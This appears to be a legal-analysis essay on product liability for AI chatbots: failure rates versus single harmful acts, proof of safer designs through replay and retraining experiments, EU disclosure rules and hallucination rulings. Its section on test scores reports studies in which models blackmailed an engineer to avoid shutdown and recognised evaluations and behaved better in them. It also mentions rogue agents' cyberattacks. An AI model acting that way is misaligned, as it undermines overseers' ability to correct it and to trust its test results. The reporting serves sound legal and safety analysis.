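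Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin argued in 2019 that the traditional inquiry into defects would break down for highly automated vehicles, because trials would become costly disputes about obscure engineering failures. They wanted manufacturers to pay for injuries from such vehicles without any finding of defect. Ramakrishnan thinks their worry is overblown. In ordinary cases about car design, courts consider the maker's policies, its decision to release the car and the overall fatality rate. In cases about negligent hiring or supervision, they consider evidence such as the employer's accident rates and the quality of its staff training. Courts have never needed to understand how a careless lorry driver's brain works, so he sees no reason why they must understand how a neural network works.

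In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), Philip Koopman and William Widen raise a different objection to averages. They argue that a fleet can reduce total injuries while moving the risk onto vulnerable people, so that fewer drivers might die but more pedestrians would. They would compare the computer's driving in each crash with how an attentive, sober human would have driven. The maker would not be liable for the computer's driving if it did as well as that human should have done, but if it did worse, the fleet's record would be no defence.

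### Whether a good average excuses a terrible act

An accident in San Francisco shows why their view is attractive. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. Cruise had published figures showing that its cars had fewer collisions than human drivers.

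Those figures were hardly relevant to the woman's complaint, which was about whether a car that has hit someone should move off before finding out where the person is. Within weeks, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change what their software did after a collision. The change didn't make the cars any worse at avoiding collisions, so the company could have prevented this terrible act and still kept its good average.

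The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Suppose that in a year a model talks 1,000 people out of suicide and 10 people into it. If further training would have reduced the 10 to 2 without reducing the 1,000, the lives saved don't excuse the other 8 deaths. If the same training would have made the model so wary of the subject that it talked only 900 people out of suicide, the developer has a serious defence. The model's record is the same in both cases, but under the risk-utility test the answer depends on how much of the benefit the developer would have had to give up to prevent the deaths.

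Human professionals are even less able to excuse a single failure by pointing to their average results. A surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient can't defend the lawsuit by proving that the previous 5,000 operations went well. The usual justification is that the surgeon could have counted the sponges this time. A model's developer made its choices months earlier and for everyone at once, so there may have been no moment when anyone could have prevented this particular answer. That is a good reason to judge the developer by a policy and its overall results. But it doesn't explain why a grieving family should bear the loss from a policy that benefited other people, and Keating's argument for spreading losses among users is strongest here.

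Ramakrishnan's rule is workable because the claimant supplies the transcript, which she has, and the developer supplies the failure rate, which only it can measure. If OpenAI could show that its model encouraged self-harm in one in ten million conversations with suicidal users, that it had tested for this behaviour, and that nobody had found a way to do better, a jury might well decide that it had taken reasonable care. If OpenAI had never measured the rate, the jury would have little evidence beyond the transcript.

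Judging a model by a single harmful act would work only if courts kept the category of malfunctions small, because they couldn't hold 1,000 trials a day for a chatbot that fails 1,000 times a day. Transcripts can also mislead. If a novelist asks for a scene in which one character urges another to jump, the chatbot's words could match those in the worst real case. The comparison with human wrongdoing helps here, because nobody would prosecute a co-author for writing that scene, but it helps less when a user who is really in danger says he is writing a novel.

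### The SAFE AI Act

The draft Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act, could make a single act enough for liability in some cases. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the bill would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, are preparing the bill. They released an outline on 19 November 2026 and the text of a discussion draft in early December, according to Targeted News Service.

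On that description, a company would have a strong claim if another company's AI agent broke into its systems. It could argue that it did not need to prove an alternative design and that the agent's good behaviour on other days was irrelevant. The man's mother in *Lyons* was also a third party, though OpenAI would say that ChatGPT only wrote to her son and took no action against her. The woman with epilepsy was a user, so a rule limited to third parties would not help her parents. There is a case for limiting the rule that way, since users get something in return for the risk and bystanders often don't.

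Much would depend on how "unintended" is interpreted. A company's published account of how its model should behave would be the obvious evidence of what it intended, which might give the company a reason to keep that account short. A developer could also argue that it knew its safeguards would miss some attacks and released the model anyway, so a miss was an expected result of a deliberate choice. It would be perverse if that argument succeeded, because it would excuse a developer that foresaw the harm but not one that was surprised by it.

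In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs's office stressed the bill's civil penalties and emergency power to stop dangerous models, but did not mention liability to injured people. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could adopt stronger protections.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, has drafted a state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, so the dispute over single acts and failure rates would remain only for smaller harms. A separate bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), on product claims, would direct courts to consider a model's human control mechanisms, its safety and security protocols,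 and the testing before its release. Under that bill, a company whose model had a low failure rate could still lose if it had skipped the tests.

Escaped and misbehaving agents have driven much of the interest in Congress. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators of both parties cited cyberattacks by rogue agents as they pressed to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

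## How to show that a safer alternative existed

A claimant who argues that OpenAI should have built a safer ChatGPT needs evidence that the company could have done so. The parents of the woman with epilepsy would look for a version of ChatGPT that handled questions about tapering better. They would have to say whether it was available when their daughter used ChatGPT, what it would have cost, what it would have made worse, and whether it would have prevented her death.

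The strongest evidence of a safer alternative usually comes from the company's own product. The best is another setting of the same product, followed by an earlier version of the model, then an experiment in which an expert retrains the model that caused the harm. Weaker evidence includes, roughly from strongest to weakest, a later version, a rival's model and a published technique.

### Other settings and earlier versions

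Suppose ChatGPT had a stricter mode for teenagers that never wrote tapering schedules. If OpenAI was running that mode for other users on the same day, it could hardly deny that the mode was feasible, and it would know what the mode cost. The parents could ask both modes their daughter's question and compare the answers. Gringras relies on this kind of evidence in arguing that a model already gives physicians the fuller answer.

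A safer setting is weaker evidence of a safer alternative if it makes the model worse in other ways. For example, a company may reserve a setting for teenagers because adults would find it nearly useless. A setting that differs from the ordinary one by a single line of the system prompt is therefore better evidence than one that differs in twenty ways.

An earlier version of the model is almost as good, since the company can go back to it within days, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025. But the company presumably replaced the earlier version because the new one was better at something. If the new model is better at spotting dangerous drug interactions but worse at handling tapering, going back would prevent some injuries but cause others. The parents would want the new model with the old one's caution, and the old model doesn't prove that anyone could have built that.

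### Retraining experiments

A retraining experiment can come close to proving that a safer alternative existed. An expert fine-tunes a copy of the model that did the harm, with one change, such as a few hundred conversations in which the assistant asks about the prescribing doctor and gives no schedule. The expert then compares the copy with the original. Since nothing else has changed, any clear difference in behaviour comes from the new training. The experiment also shows the cost of the change and, if the expert tests for over-refusal, how much of it the change causes.

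These experiments now take little time and computing power. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents, built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, that searched for ways to reduce ten known failures in another model. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on a single high-end chip. The best methods significantly reduced the failures and largely preserved the model's general ability. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not been optimising for, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the automated methods closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

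A family's lawyers could plausibly afford an experiment on that scale. But OpenAI could also cite the study to argue that, if experts closed only 20 per cent of the gap, a method found by an AI system in 2026 is poor evidence of what a reasonable team would have found in 2025. Against that, a developer has months and a large staff, not eight hours. A court should also ask how many attempts came before the successful one, because someone who tries hundreds of recipes after an accident will probably find one that would have prevented it.

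Access to the model is a bigger obstacle than money. ChatGPT's weights are on OpenAI's servers. An expert could retrain a freely available model instead, but that would prove only that the change works on that model. American procedural rules let a party inspect and test things the other side holds. A judge might read these rules to let an expert question a stored copy of ChatGPT, but retraining the copy goes further than testing it.

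### Later versions, rivals and published techniques

A later version of ChatGPT that handles drug tapering well doesn't prove that OpenAI could have achieved this sooner. New releases change many things at once, so the improvement may have depended on an expensive new round of pretraining. Later versions are most persuasive when the fix is simple and comes soon after the harm. If OpenAI added a sentence about seizure drugs to the system prompt a week after a death, it could not easily argue that the fix had depended on new research.

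If a rival's chatbot was already handling the question safely, a safer alternative was technically possible. The claimant can test the rival's chatbot without access to any company's files, at least while that version is still in service. But the rival may have had better medical data, or its chatbot may have refused far more questions. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider giving this kind of evidence more weight after a catastrophe. Under this proposal, if a developer had not used a concrete precaution already in use at a comparable company, and that precaution might plausibly have prevented the harm, the developer could face extra damages or penalties and its directors could be personally liable.

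A published technique proves only that engineers could have known about the idea from its publication date. Researchers often test their methods on small models and don't always measure what those methods make worse. A paper helps rebut a company's claim that nobody had thought of the problem, but a claimant still needs an experiment to show that the technique would have worked on ChatGPT.

A claimant who identifies a good alternative must still show that it would have prevented the injury. A safer ChatGPT might have told the daughter to ask her neurologist, but she might have stopped her medicine anyway. Ramakrishnan notes that in failure-to-warn cases judges often presume that the injured person would have heeded a proper warning. The same presumption would make sense for a safer answer, since that answer would have contained the warning.

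### An invented replay experiment

The following example is invented. An expert sends the same question about tapering 1,000 times to the version that a user had and 1,000 times to a newer version. The old version writes a dangerous schedule 30 times and the new one 6 times. The failure rates are p₀ = 3.0 per cent and p₁ = 0.6 per cent, a difference of 2.4 percentage points. Since chatbots choose their words partly at random, another 1,000 replays would give slightly different counts. The usual formula for a 95 per cent interval, with n replays of each version, is

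(p₀ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n),

which gives a range of about 1.2 to 3.6 points. The new version is almost certainly safer on this question.

A civil court also needs to know whether the new version would more likely than not have prevented the harm. The share of such harms that it would have avoided is

1 − p₁/p₀ = 1 − 6/30 = 80 per cent,

which is comfortably over half. If the new version had failed 18 times, the share would be 40 per cent, and the claimant would lose on this evidence even though the new version had the better score. To pass, the new version has to fail fewer than 15 times, which is half the old count. Courts have used the same arithmetic for drugs. In the *Daubert* litigation over Bendectin, a medicine for morning sickness, a federal appeals court applying California law held in 1995 that the claimants needed evidence that the drug had more than doubled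 the risk of birth defects.

Comparing rates makes sense even when the user received only one answer, because it separates the effect of the new design from the luck of asking again. The new version would have given that user a safe answer 994 times out of 1,000, but asking the old version again would have produced one 970 times out of 1,000 with no change in design. The 80 per cent figure measures what the new design contributed, which is the fall from 30 unsafe answers per 1,000 to 6.

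With these counts, the 95 per cent interval for the share avoided runs from about 52 to 92 per cent, so the claimant only just meets the threshold. With 18 failures, the interval runs from below zero to about 66 per cent, so 1,000 replays are too few to show that the newer version is safer at all. The expert should therefore run 10,000 replays.

A perfect score would not prove that the new version is completely safe either. If its true failure rate were 0.3 per cent, it would still get through 1,000 replays without a failure about one time in twenty. At that rate, if 100,000 people asked the question in a year, about 300 would get a dangerous schedule.

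The replays must also reproduce the original conditions, including the system prompt, the filters and anything the memory feature had stored about the user. The expert should vary the wording, because the company may have fixed the model's answer only to the exact question in the lawsuit. The expert should also test both versions on ordinary questions from nurses and patients, to measure the lost usefulness that the cost-benefit formula requires.

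Long conversations are much harder to replay. Once the new version answers differently, the user's next message no longer fits, because the user was replying to the original answer. The expert could have another model play the user, but then the jury has to believe the imitation is realistic.

### Which date counts

Most American courts ask whether a safer design existed when the product was sold. That date works for a car, but a company may update a hosted chatbot every few weeks. Suppose a version goes into service in January, researchers publish a way to make it safer in March, a user is harmed in June, and the company adopts the technique in August. If the court uses the January date, the safer design did not yet exist, but if it uses June, the company had three months to adopt it.

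June seems closer to the right date, because a company that runs a model on its own servers decides every day whether to keep running it. But it would be unfair to count a technique published the day before the harmful answer, because the company needs time to test a change, and a hurried update could injure someone else. So the sensible date is that of the harmful answer, minus a reasonable time for testing.

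The parties also have to establish which model gave the answer. Companies sometimes serve two versions on the same day to compare them, and only the server logs show which user got which version.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive deals with updates more directly. Under Article 11, a maker normally escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Being able to supply updates counts as control. So OpenAI could not excuse a harmful answer in June by proving that the product was safe when released in January and that an update in May introduced the problem.

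A large enough update also counts as a new product with its own release date. The European Union applies this to software updates and to an AI system's continued learning in the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the Directive. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or raise the risk. A routine monthly update might well fall short of this threshold, while giving a chatbot the power to order medicines for its users would probably meet it.

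### Later fixes as evidence

American courts have long been wary of treating a repair made after an accident as an admission, because a company might delay repairs if it expected a jury to hear about them. In federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars evidence of a later measure, such as a fix to a model, that would have made the injury less likely, if the claimant offers it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning.

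One exception to the rule is that a claimant may use the fix to prove that a precaution was feasible, but only if the company disputes that it was. OpenAI could therefore keep evidence of an update from the jury by conceding that it could have made the change earlier. That concession would give the claimant a large part of what the alternative-design test requires, though OpenAI could still argue that the change made the product worse or would not have saved this user.

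Rule 407 covers only measures that come after the claimant's injury. If OpenAI changes ChatGPT on 1 June to answer questions about seizure drugs differently, the rule applies to that change in a suit over an injury in May but not in one over an injury in July. With dozens of suits pending, the rule could cover the same update in some and not in others. Many federal courts also limit the rule to the repair itself, so a company's investigation of what went wrong may be admissible even when the resulting fix is not.

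California is more generous to claimants. Its Evidence Code bars using later safety measures to prove "negligence or culpable conduct", but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the bar does not apply to strict product liability. In that case, the maker had switched a vehicle's gearbox from aluminium to iron after the accident. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would risk many more injuries and lawsuits by refusing to improve its product, just to keep the improvement out of one trial. That reasoning seems even stronger for a chatbot, because one update protects every user at once.

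The families in the San Francisco proceeding could therefore use OpenAI's later changes for their strict liability claims but not for their negligence claims. A judge would have to tell jurors to consider the changes for one purpose and ignore them for the other, which would be hard for them to do. In *Lyons*, which is in federal court, Rule 407 would normally apply to both kinds of claim.

European courts have more freedom. They must consider a recall or other safety intervention, including one by the company, but under the recitals an intervention does not create a presumption of a defect.

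### When a better score misleads

Every comparison between versions assumes that a model that does better in a test is safer in use. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give good reasons to doubt this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They were trying to correct a failure Anthropic had found in its own models. When a fictional scenario gave a model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown, the model sometimes chose the unethical option. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 per cent of the time, averaged over three tests.

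The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. Training on examples in which the assistant also explained its values reduced it to about 3 per cent, and using nearly three times as much of that data reduced it to about 1 per cent. Calculated as in the replay example, the last version would have avoided about 95 per cent of the failures. But training on scenarios so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which put the model in other situations.

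A very different set of examples, in which the user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, worked better. It matched the largest set's result on the test with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did better on an audit. Anthropic had the same experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it sold. After training on scenarios similar to the test, the model almost never blackmailed anyone during testing. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

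In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes more generally that alignment training, the part of training meant to make a model behave well, often generalises poorly. Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A chatbot trained to refuse the tapering question at issue in a lawsuit might therefore still write a dangerous schedule for a different drug. Small details can matter too, as Kutasov and colleagues found when Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often if the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

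Models may also recognise a test and behave better in it than they do with real users. In its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's safety testing, OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. Counting how often a model mentions a test isn't enough to detect this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. When Anthropic used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. Lindsey expects written reasoning to become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

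This makes a small improvement in a test score weaker evidence than the same improvement would be for a car's brakes, which can't detect when they are being tested. It doesn't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves worse with real users.

Once a lawsuit has put a harmful conversation into court filings and newspapers, that conversation may end up in the training data of later models. A later version could then pass a replay of the conversation partly because it was trained on accounts of the case. To avoid this problem with the blackmail scenario, Kutasov and colleagues deliberately used models whose pretraining predated its publication. An expert should test with new questions of the same kind, which the developer has never seen.

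The best check is to compare the two versions' answers in conversations with real users, which only the company has. If dangerous schedules fell from 30 to 6 per 1,000 relevant conversations after an update, the model's ability to recognise tests could not explain the fall.

### Who has to produce the evidence

In the United States, claimants obtain a company's files through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the claimants in the San Francisco cases will ask for internal safety evaluations, messages about product plans, and records of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. These documents may not be enough, because a company may never have tested the alternative that a claimant needs.

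European claimants have traditionally had much weaker rights to see the other side's documents. Under Article 9 of the Directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can now have the court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in a form people can understand, which matters a great deal for training records.

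According to the recitals, the evidence can include documents that the company has to create by compiling or classifying what it already has. A court could presumably order OpenAI to count the dangerous schedules in its existing logs. An order to run 1,000 replays or retrain the model would be harder to justify, because it would require OpenAI to produce new evidence rather than organise what it has.

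Article 10 requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but it adds several presumptions. The court must presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose evidence it is required to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. A confident but dangerous tapering schedule is less obvious, because it might take a neurologist to spot the error.

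Another presumption seems well suited to language models. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals mention machine learning, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. This would change little in the United States, where "more likely than not" is already the ordinary standard in civil cases, but it makes a real difference to claimants in countries whose courts usually demand a high degree of probability. The maker can still rebut all of these presumptions.

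Small firms may find these rules difficult. A firm that sells a chatbot under its own name counts as a manufacturer even if it licensed the model from someone else, in which case it may have none of the training records. Article 9 requires it to disclose only what it has, but it would struggle to rebut a presumption without the developer's help. Januschewsky, who is about to release a self-built app, argues that the new liability rules matter more to small software makers than the EU's AI Act does.

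### Unknown dangers and unsolved ones

Article 11 also gives a company a defence if existing knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the state-of-the-art or development-risk defence. The test is the "objective" state of knowledge, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1997, in a case against the United Kingdom about the older directive, that the most advanced knowledge counts, provided it was accessible at the time. A technique in a public paper would normally qualify, unlike one that a rival laboratory had kept secret.

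The defence is narrow for hosted models because it takes into account what people could discover throughout the period in which the maker controlled the product. If a defect became discoverable in March, the maker cannot use the defence for an answer the model gave in June. The defence also depends on whether anyone could discover the defect, not whether anyone could fix it. A developer that knows its chatbot sometimes reinforces delusions, but does not know how to stop it, would therefore lose this defence in Europe, though it could win under section 2(b). The European claimant would still have to prove that the chatbot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. In some of the worst chatbot cases, this difference between European law and section 2(b) may matter more than all the presumptions.

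### The Future of Life Institute's bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* offered American states a different way to deal with missing evidence. This model bill is based on the premise that developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether an AI model is reasonably safe. It would keep each state's existing tests for defects and add factors for courts to consider.

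A court assessing a developer's pre-release testing would ask whether the red-teamers had enough independence, expertise, time and access to find foreseeable failures. It would also ask whether the developer tested the model for the high-risk fields in which people would foreseeably use it, which for ChatGPT would surely include medicine. The court would also consider whether the developer retested the model after significant fine-tuning and recorded any decision to release it despite known risks. Following the state of the art would not by itself protect a developer that fell short on these points.

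Developers would have to keep their test results, incident reports and logs of the model's behaviour for at least six years after release. If a developer could not produce them, the court could draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing records would have counted against the developer. This is milder than Article 10, under which a European court *must* presume a defect when a maker fails to disclose what it should. The inference would also apply only to the factors that the missing records concern. If OpenAI had lost a set of medical tests, the loss might count heavily against it over the tapering schedule, but would have little bearing on whether anyone could have switched the model off.

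The list of records surprisingly omits the weights of retired models and the system prompts and filters used with them. Without these, nobody can repeat the replay experiment on the version that caused the harm, even if the company has kept all its test reports. Storing a copy of each released version would cost a large developer very little, and a legislature considering the bill would do well to require this.

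### Whether liability discourages safety research

All these rules reward claimants for finding evidence in a company's files, which gives the company a reason not to create it. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the most serious drawbacks of relying on lawsuits to govern AI. A company can cite its study of a danger as proof of care, but a claimant can use the same study to help prove what caused an injury and to show that the company knew of the risk, which may lead to punitive damages. He thinks the problem is worse for AI than for cars or chemicals because regulators can demand tests from those industries, while regulation of AI developers is still weak. Society also depends heavily on AI developers to find out what their models might do.

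He thinks strict liability would not remove the problem, because evidence of guilty knowledge would still increase what a jury awards. Strict liability could also make some incentives worse. Victims of a cyberattack will often be unable to prove which model the attacker used if the developer published its weights, but they may be able to prove it from the logs if the developer kept the model on its own servers. A developer worried about lawsuits could therefore prefer to publish the weights, even though that is more dangerous. Under negligence, a jury could hold that choice against the developer.

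The early chatbot cases suggest that skipping tests is also risky. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, and other claimants allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into a week. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that it had tested the model thoroughly and that GPT-4o had passed tests on users' mental health. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions, a hard case to make without test results.

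Lawsuits haven't stopped companies from publishing bad news, either. Two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI released its estimate of how many messages showed signs of suicidal thinking, and Anthropic has published experiments in which its own models resort to blackmail. These examples are weak evidence against Ramakrishnan because the companies chose what to publish, and outsiders can't count the tests that lawyers advised against.

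Litigation can also reveal risks. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that private lawsuits have directly helped start car recalls, as lawyers and their experts investigated designs more closely than anyone else had. But his warning seems most convincing for the evidence that would help claimants most. Suppose a developer trains five candidate models, finds that the second gives the fewest dangerous medical answers, and releases the fourth because users like it better. Its files now contain a tested alternative design and a record of that design's drawbacks. A cautious lawyer might suggest training only one candidate next time, or not measuring medical answers at all.

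The rules on proof can weaken that advice. Under *Barker*, Article 11 or the Future of Life Institute's bill, a company that never ran the obvious tests has a harder time defending itself. These rules give a company less reason to look for dangers nobody has thought of, since no court will notice that such a test is missing. They may also encourage companies to run tests they expect to pass.

Lawmakers could instead keep some safety research out of court. A 2005 federal law lets American hospitals report errors to patient safety organisations and keeps much of that material confidential and out of lawsuits. A similar privilege for AI companies would remove a reason to avoid safety research, but it could also hide the five candidate models from the family that needs to know about them.

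Ramakrishnan would rather penalise developers for failing to investigate. The measures he thinks legislatures should consider include extra damages when a developer injures someone and either failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the risk or did not employ credible independent investigators. He doubts that any change to liability would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate the risks of their models and empower independent experts or officials to check that they do. This would produce test results even when a company's lawyers did not want them.

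## False statements: when hallucination is a defect

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that some hallucinations follow from the way models learn, and others persist because developers reward models for guessing. The paper, which had three OpenAI researchers among its four authors, is some of the best evidence for people who want to sue OpenAI over false answers. Developers choose what to reward but can't change the statistics of learning from text, so a claimant looking for a bad design would start with the rewards for guessing.

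### Why models make things up

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

A person's birthday can't be inferred from other facts about them, so a model can know it only if it appeared in the training text. Pretraining teaches a model to produce text that resembles its training text, and a biography with the wrong birthday resembles that text as closely as one with the right birthday. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves a lower limit on the resulting errors. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if everything in its training text was true.

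The proof uses the model as a judge as well as a writer. Give it an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, and count it as accepting a statement if it assigns the statement more than a certain probability. Then

writing errors ≥ 2 × judging errors − V/E − δ,

where V and E are the numbers of valid and wrong answers to a question, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. For a birthday, V/E is tiny, because only the right date and "I don't know" are valid and 364 dates are wrong. Pretraining tends to make δ small too. So a model that misjudges 10 per cent of statements about birthdays will write false ones roughly 20 per cent of the time or more.

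Other errors come from a weak model rather than a missing fact. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" across ten attempts, answering either 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, counted correctly. An error like this is much easier to call a defect because a better design demonstrably existed.

The lower limit applies only to a model that has only been pretrained. Anyone could build a system that never hallucinates from a calculator and a small database of answers, with "I don't know" as the reply to everything else. Fine-tuning can also teach a chatbot to admit ignorance, but the tests that developers use to rank their models discourage it. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit. On those nine, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday gets nothing for saying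 so, but has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring if it guesses at random.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article published with the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Response | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer given | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The older o4-mini would rank higher on a leaderboard that counted only right answers, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. Both models date from 2025 and the questions are deliberately hard, so neither error rate shows how often today's ChatGPT makes things up.

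### Walters v. OpenAI

Under the expectation test, OpenAI would argue that everyone knows chatbots make things up and that it warns users of this. One American court has accepted a similar argument, though in a defamation case.

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights organisation. ChatGPT falsely wrote that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the organisation's money. Riehl, who sat on the organisation's board, doubted the claim and established within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters still sued OpenAI. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason, of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County in Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

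She gave three independent reasons, which are quoted in a post on Eric Goldman's blog, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. He knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", he had seen repeated warnings, and the lawsuit he had asked about was more recent than the model's training data. Second, Walters failed to prove that OpenAI was at fault. Third, he conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

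The first reason depends heavily on what Riehl knew. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a new business partner and got the same accusation might well believe it, and would have no board papers to check it against. The expectation test concerns the ordinary consumer, who is likely to know less than Riehl did. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, adds that disclaimers may count for less as people come to trust AI more. Better models could therefore make the remaining hallucinations harder to excuse, because users who haven't seen a mistake for months will probably stop checking.

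Walters's lawyer argued that OpenAI was at fault because "a prudent man" would not unleash a system that makes up false statements about people, according to the ABA Journal. Judge Cason answered that knowing it can make mistakes is not enough to make a publisher negligent. If it were, no developer could operate a language model, however much care it took. She relied on OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading". Walters did not rebut this or offer evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done instead.

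A better-prepared claimant could now fill that gap. Less than four months after the ruling, OpenAI's researchers wrote that the industry's usual scoring rewards guessing, and the company called the remedy "a straightforward fix". The old case about tugs without radios established that a whole industry can be careless, so OpenAI could not settle the matter by replying that every developer used the same tests. A standard based on industry practice is especially weak here because a company as dominant as OpenAI largely sets that practice itself, as noted in the post on Eric Goldman's blog.

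### Later rulings on false statements

A Chinese court reached a similar result through different reasoning. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions. Its replies included a wrong campus address, an insistence that the address was right, a promise to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and an invitation to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there and lost. Liang, a lawyer who has written about the case, reports that neither side appealed.

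The Hangzhou court held that generative AI is not a product, so strict liability did not apply, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026). Liability then depended on whether the company had met its duty of care. Song and Wang explain that it had, because it used common techniques to improve accuracy and reminded users that answers might be wrong.

A court in Munich was much less forgiving and ruled that the AI Overviews in Google's search results are Google's own words and that Google is liable for false claims in them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, points out that the reasoning could apply to every AI service that answers questions, if it is upheld. Google is challenging the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

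The American activist Robby Starbuck is also suing Google over false statements by its AI. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed to have the case thrown out in July 2026, so Starbuck can continue, but he has not won.

None of these courts found a model's design defective. Most hallucinations that reach a court would also fit poorly under product liability law, which mainly covers injury to people and damage to property, and usually not ruined reputations or wasted legal fees. But the Florida pastor who says ChatGPT's bad medical advice delayed his care is alleging the kind of harm that product liability law was designed to cover.

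### Tools sold as reliable

In April 2026 a federal appeals court removed a poor defendant's appointed lawyer from the appeal and refused to pay the lawyer. The lawyer had admitted that CoCounsel, a legal research tool from Thomson Reuters, had invented quotations and misrepresented what cases had decided. In *When the Tool Breaks*, Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026) object that the lawyer and the defendant bore the consequences, while nobody brought a proceeding against Thomson Reuters, which had marketed the tool as reliable.

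The expectation test is much harder for such a tool to pass than for a general chatbot. People ask ChatGPT for limericks and holiday plans, and many know that it sometimes invents things. A lawyer pays for a research tool because it is supposed to find real cases, so an invented judgment defeats its purpose. A dosing tool sold to clinics would raise the same expectation of accuracy, even if it ran on the same model that families use at home.

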